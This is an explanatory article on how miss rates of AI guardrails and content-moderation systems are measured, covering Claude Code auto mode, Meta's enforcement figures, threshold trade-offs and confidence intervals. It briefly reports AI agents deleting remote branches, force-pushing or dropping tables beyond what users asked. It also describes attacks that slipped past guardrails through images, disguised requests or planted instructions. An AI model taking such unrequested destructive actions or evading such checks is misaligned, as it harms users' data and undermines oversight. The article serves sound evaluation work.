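# Miss rates of AI guardrails and enforcement systems: how they are measured and why outside verification matters

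## What is the miss rate of an AI guardrail?

A guardrail is an automated check on an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions that blocks what a policy forbids. Its miss rate is the share of real violations that it lets through. If 1,000 forbidden requests reach a chatbot's filter and 200 get past it, the miss rate is 20%. Statisticians call this the false-negative rate. For a medical test, it is the share of sick patients who test negative. The enforcement system is everything used to apply the policy, which usually includes fixed rules, human reviewers and penalties as well as the guardrail.

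A filter on chatbot requests is the most familiar example of a guardrail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to recognise conversations about building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange. It sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more computation and can refuse them.

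Social media platforms use classifiers to moderate users' posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removes a post automatically only when its software is very confident of a violation. Rosen (2021), then the company's vice president of integrity, explained in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that doubtful posts may get less distribution or go to a human reviewer instead. Such a classifier mostly judges what people write, so it is a guardrail only in a loose sense. Its miss rate is calculated the same way, though, and platforms have published figures about their errors for years.

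The third example is a gate on an agent's commands. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's machine. By default it used to ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier makes that decision instead. The gate is meant to prevent incidents like those in the company's log, where one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another attempted migrations against a production database. Fixed rules let harmless steps, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a human. The classifier is the guardrail, and the fixed rules and the human belong to the enforcement system.

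### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item (a request, a post, a command) either violates the policy or does not, and the guardrail either blocks it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. People can dispute whether a given item is a violation, but calculating the basic rates requires treating that question as settled. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations, and its guardrail has a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

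| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 800 caught | 200 missed | 1,000 |
| Permitted action | 4,995 wrongly blocked | 994,005 rightly passed | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Each of the usual rates divides one cell or total in this table by another, and most confusion about these rates comes from the choice of denominator.

| Rate | Formula | In the example |
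|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false-negative rate) | missed ÷ all violations | 20% |
| Catch rate (recall, sensitivity) | caught ÷ all violations | 80% |
| False-positive rate | wrongly blocked ÷ all permitted items | 0.5% |
| Precision | caught ÷ everything blocked | 13.8% |
| Prevalence | all violations ÷ all items | 0.1% |
| Violations among passed items | missed ÷ everything passed | 0.02%, about 1 in 5,000 |

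Precision is low here because permitted actions outnumber violations 999 to 1. Although the guardrail wrongly blocks only one permitted action in 200, it makes more than six wrong blocks for every violation it catches. If 10% of actions were violations, a guardrail with the same error rates would have a precision of about 95%.

Research papers write the miss rate as a conditional probability. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) studies guardrails made from a language model and a written instruction. It uses y = 1 to mean that an input is malicious and f = 0 to mean that the guardrail passes it. The miss rate is then Pr(f = 0 | y = 1), the fraction of malicious inputs that the guardrail passes. Swapping the two sides gives Pr(y = 1 | f = 0), the fraction of passed inputs that are malicious. The two expressions look almost alike, but in the example the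 first is 20% and the second is 0.02%.

### Why "99.98% is fine" and "one in five gets through" are both true

A company running this guardrail could truthfully announce that 99.98% of the actions it passes are fine, and a critic could truthfully answer that it misses one violation in five. Both figures are based on the same 200 missed violations. The company counts them as a share of the 994,205 actions that passed, while the critic counts them as a share of the 1,000 violations.

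The critic's figure is much more useful for judging the guardrail. Only one in a thousand of the agent's attempted actions was a violation, so 99.9% of the actions that go ahead would be fine even with no guardrail. Most of the reassurance in "99.98%" therefore comes from the agent's good behaviour. The company's figure also isn't enough to calculate the miss rate. If a second agent attempted ten times as many violations, 10,000 in a million actions, and its guardrail missed only 2% of them, 200 would still pass and about 99.98% of the actions that passed would still be fine. The company's figure does indicate how much harm remains for the people affected by the agent's actions, and for them it may be the figure that matters.

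Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, has the same weakness. The guardrail in the example is 99.48% accurate, but one that never blocked anything would be 99.9% accurate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, found that even a simple classifier reached 95% accuracy on their data because violations were so scarce. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, and they argued that "accuracy" should be read as precision and recall.

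Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives two rates for the same wrongful removals, about one in ten of the items the company removed and less than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced.

Meta's best-known safety figure, prevalence, also needs careful reading. Meta defines it as the estimated share of content views that were of violating content, so each post counts once per view. Because the company samples what people viewed, the figure excludes posts that it removed before anyone saw them. This makes the figure closer to the last row of the table above than to the prevalence row. Like the measure in that last row, it can fall because moderation improved or because people posted fewer violations.

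### The blocking threshold

Most classifiers give each item a score, say from 0 to 1, and the guardrail blocks items that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. Violations tend to score high and permitted items low, but the two groups overlap. For example, a developer's legitimate clean-up command can look very much like a destructive one. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted items, and raising it does the reverse. A guardrail can have a miss rate of zero because it blocks everything, or a false-positive rate of zero because it blocks nothing, so neither rate alone shows that a guardrail is useful.

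An operator can reduce both misses and false alarms only by using a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless content. Otherwise, reducing one type of error increases the other. When Meta loosened its filters in 2025, Index on Censorship quoted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that "we're going to catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

A guardrail that is a language model answering "safe" or "unsafe" also has a threshold, though it is less obvious. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of a guardrail adapted to a local linguistic context, derives a score from the probability the model assigns to the first token (the first word or piece of a word) of its answer. The wording of the instruction can also act as a threshold. Claude Code's auto mode runs its classifier in two stages, which receive the same input except for the final instruction. The first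 stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking" and answer immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons before deciding.

Anthropic found that stage one alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones, while the full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%. Adding stage two reduced wrongful blocks but increased misses because it reviews only the actions that stage one flags. It can release those actions, but it can't catch any that stage one missed.

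At those rates, in the example of a million actions with 1,000 violations, stage one alone would miss 66 violations and wrongly block about 84,900 permitted actions. The full pipeline would miss 170 and wrongly block about 4,000, avoiding nearly 800 wrong blocks for each additional miss. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic reckons that a wrong block usually makes the agent retry once, while a miss might mean somebody loses a database. The answer also depends on how common violations are, and the example only assumes a rate.

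Developers balance misses against false positives in different ways. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, uses two thresholds. One maximises the sum of the catch rate and the share of permitted items that pass (the Youden index). This gives a percentage point of either error equal weight, though in the example a point of miss rate is 10 violations and a point of false-positive rate is 9,990 permitted actions. The other threshold is the lowest score that any known harmful example received, so the classifier catches all the known examples but can still miss a new violation that scores lower.

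Cunningham and colleagues started with the other error, wrongful refusals. They set the thresholds of the classifiers they were comparing so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot dialogues, and then had testers try to get past them. Holding refusals equal makes the comparison fair, since otherwise a classifier might win because its setting was stricter and not because it was better. They could set the first stage of their two-stage design much more cautiously, because a flag there uses some extra computing but doesn't refuse the user. That stage sent about 10% of traffic on to the second. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, against 0.38% for its predecessor, a rate that they say had limited the older system's viability. These two figures are shares of all traffic and include correct refusals, so the share wrongly refused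 can be no higher.

A guardrail's miss rate and its rate of wrongful blocks describe its performance only on the kind of violation tested. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of cases. On a curated set of violations, it missed 15% and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted items. On AgentDojo, a test suite in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from its user's task, it missed 46% and wrongly blocked 10%. The AgentDojo set has only 35 planted instructions, but the gap is wide, and a plausible explanation is that categories written for harmful text only partly cover harmful actions.

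Differences between products are as large. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, compares 18 guardrail models and finds that they balance the two errors very differently. It singles out PolyGuard-8B as one of the better balanced, though that model still missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. In the example of a million actions, that false-positive rate would wrongly block about 91,000, far more than most people would tolerate in a tool they use all day.

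### Wrong blocks draw complaints, misses usually leave no record

False positives are easier to notice than misses, because someone whose post disappears or whose command fails knows at once and can complain. Developers measure the errors that people complain about. *TWGuard* tracks the false-positive rate because its developers found in deployment that false positives spoil the user's experience and raise maintenance costs. Meta's *False Positive Volume* gives lost trust and frustration as reasons for counting wrongful removals.

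In an enforcement system's logs, a missed violation looks the same as an item that was rightly allowed. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows how much an outsider can infer from the records such a system leaves. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, so at least some of the surge was wrongful blocking. This evidence is rough because many people never appeal. Misses leave no such evidence, because nobody appeals when a violation passes. Davy compares the problem to the "dark figure" in criminology, the crimes missing from official statistics because nobody reports them.

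Users report some of the violations they see, but their reports are a poor measure of how many go unreported. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), a study from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, found only a weak correlation between the measured prevalence of violations and confirmed user reports.

The number of actions a guardrail blocked does not reveal its miss rate either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a denial in about 10% of one customer's sessions as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But denials include wrong blocks as well as caught violations, and a 10% denial rate is compatible with almost any miss rate. Facebook's "proactive detection rate" for hate speech had a similar flaw. It rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but it measured the share of removed hate speech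 that the company had found before a user reported it. Rosen himself wrote that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Misses are also harder to find than wrong blocks. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision by reviewing a sample of the items it acted on. In the worked example, those items would be the 5,795 blocked actions, and most of the ones a reviewer checked would be wrong blocks. The 200 misses are among the 994,205 passed actions, and a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those at random would most likely find none. The overview of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision (around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram) and prevalence for several kinds of content, but no miss rate.

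Anthropic's test sets for auto mode are similarly lopsided. The company measured the false-positive rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions. The second set is small because an agent first had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then had to capture and label it. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it, so the set could not include dangerous actions that went through unnoticed.

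## What counts as a miss, and out of what total?

The worked example assumed there were 1,000 violations. For a real guardrail, a tester has to decide which actions were violations, whether to count single actions or whole sessions, whether to include violations that the guardrail never examined, and whether a lost database counts the same as a lost scratch file. Two testers who decide differently can publish very different miss rates for the same guardrail without either making a mistake.

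### The same command can be allowed or forbidden

The same refund can be routine or a violation, depending on whether the clerk still has a manager's authority to issue it. A guardrail that checks only the refund can't distinguish the two cases.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, built a test from such contrasts. Each of its fifty scenarios puts one operation, such as a payment or a code deployment, into four contexts that differ only in the evidence of permission. The written policy permits the operation in two of them and forbids it in the other two, so a guardrail that blocks everything or allows everything gets half the contexts wrong. The final test used forty of the scenarios, giving 80 forbidden and 80 permitted requests. Whenever a guardrail allowed a request, the operation ran in a local environment and a separate check confirmed its effect.

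| Guardrail | Forbidden requests let through, of 80 | Miss rate | Permitted requests stopped, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, given the policy | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, given the policy | 6 | 7.5% | 15 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 17.5% | 8 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 21% | 11 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 59% | 34 |
| Nemotron, given the policy | 58 | 72.5% | 4 |
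| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 90% | 0 |

Jing and colleagues included Qwen3Guard, at the bottom, as a control. It sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, and a refund request contains no harmful text, whoever makes it. The 90% is a poor score on authorisation, but it is little evidence of how well Qwen3Guard catches the content it was built for.

The better scores don't reliably carry over to other tests either. Jing and colleagues also ran three of the guardrails on 1,215 requests taken from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two authorisation systems that use a formal policy to determine whether a request is permitted. Qwen3.5-9B let through 261 of the 448 forbidden requests, or 58%, compared with 7.5% on the scenarios written in ordinary language. Safeguard let through 12 and Qwen3.5-27B let through one.

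A malfunction can also produce a count of zero misses. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-9B had to list the policy's requirements and its evidence along with its decision. None of the 80 forbidden requests got through, but the model denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it couldn't read the model's answers. Only 10 of the 80 permitted requests went ahead. Forcing the answers into a readable format kept the misses at zero and let 71 permitted requests through. In three later runs, with more randomness in the model's answers, the repaired version missed 6, 0 and 3 forbidden requests.

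Three annotators with security expertise had to supply the ground truth, the labels taken as correct, for the ordinary-language scenarios. They labelled all 200 contexts independently and agreed on 186. Discussion of the other 14 overturned the initial majority label for three. In two contexts, an approval was still active, but on a strict reading the text didn't establish that the right person had issued it. The final labels treat both as permitted, and all eight guardrails let both through. On the strict reading, the two guardrails with perfect scores would each have had 2 misses out of 82, a miss rate of 2.4%.

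It is harder to decide what counts as a miss in real sessions than in written scenarios. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the existing history. Anthropic counts this as a violation because the user never mentioned force-pushing, though some users would probably say they had asked for it. A miss rate of 17% on 52 dangerous actions means about nine misses. If a second reviewer decided that users had authorised three of those nine, the rate would fall to 6 out of 49, or 12%.

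Harmful side effects raise a similar difficulty. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a checker that runs a command in an isolated copy of the environment and reports what changed. It describes two commands that auto mode allowed, both exactly as the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database migration that also dropped three tables. If the policy forbids only commands the user didn't request, neither is a miss. But Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to judge an action by its real-world impact, and by that standard both are misses.

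Labelling standards can also change between measurements. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the sample.

### Counting actions, sessions, users or views

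Suppose a guardrail misses 4 of 20 violations, and the 20 occurred in ten sessions, two in each. The miss rate per violation is 20%. If the four misses were in four different sessions, at least one violation got through in 40% of sessions; if they were in two sessions, at least one got through in 20%. A tester who counts a session as missed only when the guardrail stopped nothing in it would report 0% in the first case and 20% in the second. If all ten sessions belonged to one person, at least one violation got through for 100% of users.

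The right unit for counting misses depends on what a catch achieves. One destructive command can ruin a database, so its owner wants to know how often any such command gets through. A platform that closes an account at the first proven fraud needs to catch each fraudster only once, so it may be able to tolerate a high miss rate per action.

The count of violations also depends on what counts as one action. Auto mode's classifier treats several commands joined in one line as a single action, so an agent that deletes five folders commits one violation if it joins the commands and five if it issues them separately. Some harm appears only over several steps. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. The guardrail checks each click separately, so it doesn't detect a series of safe clicks that together do harm. Such a series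 is a miss when counted by session, but not when counted by click, because no single click is a violation. The test by Jing and colleagues covers only single decisions, so its miss rates leave out this kind of harm.

Social media platforms often count views. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) gave the reason: hate speech that a million people see in ten minutes does far more damage than a post that ten people see in half an hour. Pinterest's *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* writes the measure as

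θ = Σ CⱼYⱼ ÷ Σ Cⱼ

where Cⱼ is the number of views that item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. If three violating posts slip through, one with 9,000 views and two with 10 each, the first accounts for a third of the missed posts and 99.8% of the violating views.

Like Meta's prevalence figure, this measure excludes from its total any posts that the platform removes before anyone sees them, so it can't serve as a miss rate.

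### Violations that never reach the guardrail

Tests usually feed every violation to the guardrail. In use, some violations bypass it, because they arrive in a form it can't read or because a fixed rule lets them past. Coverage is the share of violations that do reach the guardrail. If coverage is c, the guardrail misses a share m of what it sees, and nothing else stops the rest, then

end-to-end miss rate = (1 − c) + c × m

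Suppose that 40% of violations never reach a guardrail, and the guardrail misses 20% of those that do. Out of 100 violations, 40 bypass it and it misses 12 of the remaining 60, so the end-to-end miss rate is 52%. A perfect classifier would reduce this only to 40%, while raising coverage from 60% to 90% with the same classifier would reduce it to 28%.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent a chatbot 100 harmful requests as plain text and then as pictures of the same words. Two guardrails that read only text, WildGuard and Llama-Guard-3-8B, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests and none of the pictures. A third guardrail, which also reads images, blocked 99 either way. The text-only guardrails had no coverage of pictures because the software discarded each image before calling them, so they passed every harmless picture too. If 40% of harmful requests came as pictures,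 Llama Guard's end-to-end miss rate would be about 51%, compared with 19% for text alone.

Coverage gaps can be deliberate. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without calling the classifier, because that saves time and the user can review the edits through version control. A harmful edit there raises the end-to-end miss rate but not the classifier's own. The click guardrail in *Visual Confused Deputy* also can't detect harm in what the agent types, such as the body of an email or a command in a terminal.

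Some of a user's rules may have no automated check behind them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined how many of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files, where users write instructions for Claude Code, could be enforced by the product's built-in controls. A classifier put the share at 16.6%, which according to the paper is well above what its human labels support. The classifier tended to count a rule as enforceable when a control could block the command or file the rule named, even if the control couldn't express the rule's full condition. For example, permission patterns can't express "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect the content of what the agent commits. The 16.6% is a share of rules, and the share of violations the controls could block may be higher or lower, depending on which rules agents break.

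Prevalence estimates can also leave out parts of a platform. Meta bases its estimates on the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views. It excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, so violations there don't count toward the published figure.

### Giving severe violations more weight

A plain miss rate counts every violation equally. Suppose that out of 100 violations, 90 are minor and 10 are severe, and two guardrails each miss 20. Guardrail A misses 20 minor ones, while guardrail B misses 10 minor ones and all 10 severe ones. Both have a miss rate of 20%, but guardrail B is clearly worse.

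A weighted miss rate is the total weight of the missed violations divided by the total weight of all violations. If a severe violation counts as 100 minor ones, the total weight is 1,090. A's weighted miss rate is 20 ÷ 1,090, or 1.8%, and B's is 1,010 ÷ 1,090, or 93%. The result depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. If a severe violation counts as only 10 minor ones, A's rate becomes 10.5% and B's becomes 58%.

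Meta says it measures prevalence by views on the assumption that harm is proportional to them, so within one category, a mild violation seen by 1,000 people counts 1,000 times as much as a vicious one seen by one person.

Reporting each level of severity separately avoids having to choose weights. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety system had flagged, on a scale from 0 (a reversible action confined to the user's workspace) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), with 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions in which a person approved each step, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures separate serious harm from trivial harm, but they aren't miss rates. Their denominator is flagged sessions, so they also depend on how often the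 agent attempted something harmful and on which sessions the safety system flagged.

### The proactive rate leaves out everything nobody found

Suppose users post 100,000 violations and the platform removes 4,000 of them. Its software found 3,880 of those 4,000 before any user reported them. The proactive rate, the share of removed items that the platform found first, is 3,880 ÷ 4,000, or 97%. The enforcement system missed 96,000 of the 100,000 violations, so its miss rate is 96%.

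One rate can improve while the other worsens. If the platform makes reporting easier and removes another 3,880 posts because users reported them, the miss rate falls to 92%, but the proactive rate drops to 49%, which makes enforcement look much worse.

Outside events also change the proactive rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the software recognises the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though detection has not improved or worsened. Meta's policies also affect the rate. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q3 2021* (2021) explains that an insult and a joke between friends can look alike, so the company sometimes requires a report from the person concerned before it removes a post for bullying. Each such removal lowers the proactive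 rate because it follows a report.

The proactive detection rate falls when software finds fewer violations or when users report more of them. Social Media Today, a trade news site, reported a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying and harassment and concluded that more users were seeing violations. That may be correct, but it can't be established from the proactive rate.

### Prevalence can halve with the same miss rate

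If the platform removes the posts it catches before anyone sees them, prevalence is the product of several things:

prevalence = violations posted × miss rate × average views per missed post ÷ all views

If a platform misses 20% of 1,000 violating posts, it misses 200. If each of those gets 50 views and the platform has 10 million views in total, prevalence is 10,000 ÷ 10 million, or 0.1%. If users post only 500 violations in the next quarter, prevalence falls to 0.05% even though the miss rate is still 20%. Prevalence would fall by the same amount if the platform showed each missed post to half as many people.

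The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook fell by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. Rosen credited much of the fall to better AI systems, but he also said the company reduced the distribution of doubtful posts. The fall alone therefore doesn't show how much was due to catching more violations. Rosen argued for using prevalence because it shows how much hate speech people actually see, which a miss rate doesn't.

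### Attack success rate credits the guardrail with the model's refusals

Testers who act as attackers usually report an attack success rate, the share of their attempts that reach the harmful goal. This rate counts an attempt as a failure whether the guardrail blocked it or the model behind the guardrail refused.

Zhang and colleagues counted the guardrail's blocks separately from the model's refusals. When a guardrail blocks a request, it sends a fixed refusal message in place of the model's answer, so a tester can count the blocks by matching that message exactly. They put WildGuard in front of two models and sent 100 harmful requests at a time, disguised as programming tasks or formal logic. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the models refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard accounted for 41–45% of the refusals. The attack success rate was between 25% and 48%, while WildGuard's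 miss rate was 70–72%.

When the request came as a picture, WildGuard's share was 0% and every refusal came from the model. Its share reached 99%, and the attack success rate fell to 1%, when the testers let WildGuard read the original request behind the disguise. An operator could never do that, since the attacker sends only the disguised version, but a reader who saw only the 1% figure would conclude that WildGuard was excellent.

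A strong model can hide a weak guardrail in the same way. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack several programming agents with malicious instructions placed in material the agents would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. But the average success rate against those models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards. Because the models resisted nearly every attack unaided, the test provided almost no information about auto mode's miss rate.

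The same test is more informative about OpenAI's Codex, a competing agent, because its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted fewer of the attacks. When the model had full access and no review of its actions, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% in Codex's automatic review mode. If the review was the only difference, it let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

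## How precise is a miss rate measured on a test set?

Testers usually measure a miss rate by collecting items that people have labelled as violations, running the guardrail on each one and counting how many it lets through. If it lets through 5 out of 50, the measured miss rate is 10%. A different 50 would probably have given a different count, so the rate over all violations of that kind could plausibly be 5% or nearly 20%.

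### Harmless items add no precision

A confidence interval turns this uncertainty into a range. If testers kept drawing 50 fresh violations at random and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The most common formula, where p is the measured miss rate and n is the number of violations, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

This works poorly for small tests and low rates. One miss in 50 gives a range from −2% to 6%, and no misses gives 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the guardrail perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals of this type for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommended either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in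 the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula, which in the same notation is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 5 misses in 50, the middle of the interval is 12.9% and it extends 8.5 points either way, so it runs from about 4% to 21%. The choice among the better methods makes little difference. For 8 cases out of 30, the worked example in NIST's *PROPORTION CONFIDENCE LIMITS*, the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 44% and the "exact" interval from 12% to 46%.

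| Violations in the test | Misses | Measured miss rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 500 | 50 | 10% | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 8.3% to 12.0% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many violations. Adding harmless items doesn't narrow it, because the miss rate is calculated only from violations. A set of 50 violations and 10,000 harmless items gives the same interval, 4% to 21%, as the 50 violations alone, though it measures the false-positive rate very precisely. A developer who advertises a test on "over 10,000 items" may therefore have only a rough estimate of the miss rate.

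### No misses doesn't mean a miss rate of zero

Suppose a guardrail's true miss rate is m. The chance that it catches n independent violations in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that would still give a clean result in 5% of tests, set

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When m is small, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If there are no misses in n cases, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications.

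A test with no misses in 50 violations is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%. A tester needs about 300 violations without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The two guardrails that missed none of the 80 forbidden requests in the test by Jing and colleagues could therefore have a miss rate of nearly 4% on such requests. That limit may be too low, because the 80 requests came from 40 scenarios, two from each. If a guardrail always handled both requests in a scenario the same way, the test had only 40 independent cases, and the limit rises to 7.5%.

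### Fifty runs of one scenario aren't fifty cases

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so testers often run each scenario several times. Running ten scenarios 50 times each produces 500 results. But a guardrail that recognises a disguised deletion command once will probably recognise it the other 49 times, and the repeats provide no evidence about disguises outside the test set.

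Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeats add. They had 16 models write solutions to 99 programming problems, running each problem five times per prompt. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem, written ρ, had a median of 0.744, where 0 would mean independent runs and 1 identical ones. With R runs per problem, a calculation that treats every run as independent understates the variance by a factor of

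1 + (R − 1)ρ

For five runs the factor is about 4, so an interval that treats the runs as independent is half as wide as it should be. The 495 runs gave about as much information as 124 independent ones. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%.

With the same correlation, the 500 results from ten scenarios would carry about as much information as 13 independent cases. A guardrail's correlation could be higher or lower, because Zhou and colleagues measured models writing code at a single randomness setting. If repeats of a scenario always agreed, the 500 results would be equivalent to ten cases. The upper limit on the miss rate after no misses would then be 26%, while dividing 3 by 500 would give 0.6%.

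Repeats do help answer the narrower question of how a system performs on exactly those scenarios. For that question, Zhou and colleagues found that the ordinary interval is about twice as wide as it should be. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate ρ.

Rewordings of one attack cause the same trouble as repeats. Suppose a tester writes ten attacks and makes ten versions of each, and the guardrail misses every version of two attacks and catches everything else. The measured miss rate is 20%, and the ordinary Wilson interval for 20 misses in 100 runs from 13% to 29%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) for such groups:

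SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and s̄ is the average of s. The sum counts every pair of different cases in the same group twice, once in each order. In this example the correction raises the standard error from 4 points to 12.6, the same as for ten independent cases. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, from Statistics Canada, extends the Wilson interval to grouped data like this by replacing n with an effective sample size. With an effective size of 10, the interval for the miss rate runs from 6% to 51%.

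Such grouping is common. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found related prompts in widely used benchmarks and concluded that the usual analysis overstates the number of independent samples. A correction for grouping can also be too small when there are few groups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), AI test sets often draw on only two to ten sources, so a tester with a fixed budget may gain more from a new source of violations than from more violations of the kind already in the set.

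### Wrong labels can double a miss rate or halve it

All these intervals assume that the labels are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 "violations" in a test set are really harmless, and the guardrail rightly passes them. Of the 950 real violations it misses 4%, or 38. The tester counts 88 misses in 1,000 and reports 8.8%, more than twice the true rate. If a share h of the labelled violations is harmless and the guardrail passes all of those,

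measured miss rate = h + (1 − h) × true miss rate

Because some labels are wrong, even a flawless guardrail would have a measured miss rate of 5% on this set. The better the guardrail, the larger the share of its measured miss rate that comes from wrong labels.

A harmless share of 5% is not extreme. *SALUS* (2026) audited widely used benchmarks that test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. It estimated that 39% of the tasks in BIRD had annotation errors, or 37% after an update, and that 27% of the tasks in Spider did. These figures show that a popular test set can have many labeling errors, but they don't carry over to guardrail tests, because the labels in these benchmarks are more intricate than "violation" or "harmless".

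The audit used an automated checker, which also makes mistakes. To correct for them, people labelled a random sample of 200 tasks from each version, which gave the checker's true-positive and false-positive rates. If a checker flags 30% of all tasks, catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the true error rate is (30 − 10) ÷ (80 − 10), or about 29%. The same arithmetic can correct a miss rate if someone has checked a sample carefully enough to measure the labeller's errors.

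Labels can also be wrong in the opposite direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that converted reviewers' comments on contracts into labels. If a record lacked a particular string, the program labelled the clause harmless, even when the reviewer had written that it was a violation. Once, an AI agent correctly flagged a contract for lacking mandatory tax clauses, but the test counted this as a false positive. Another test case, in a set of 47, required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. An agent that analysed the contract honestly would fail this case, so a perfect score on the set would have been a warning sign.

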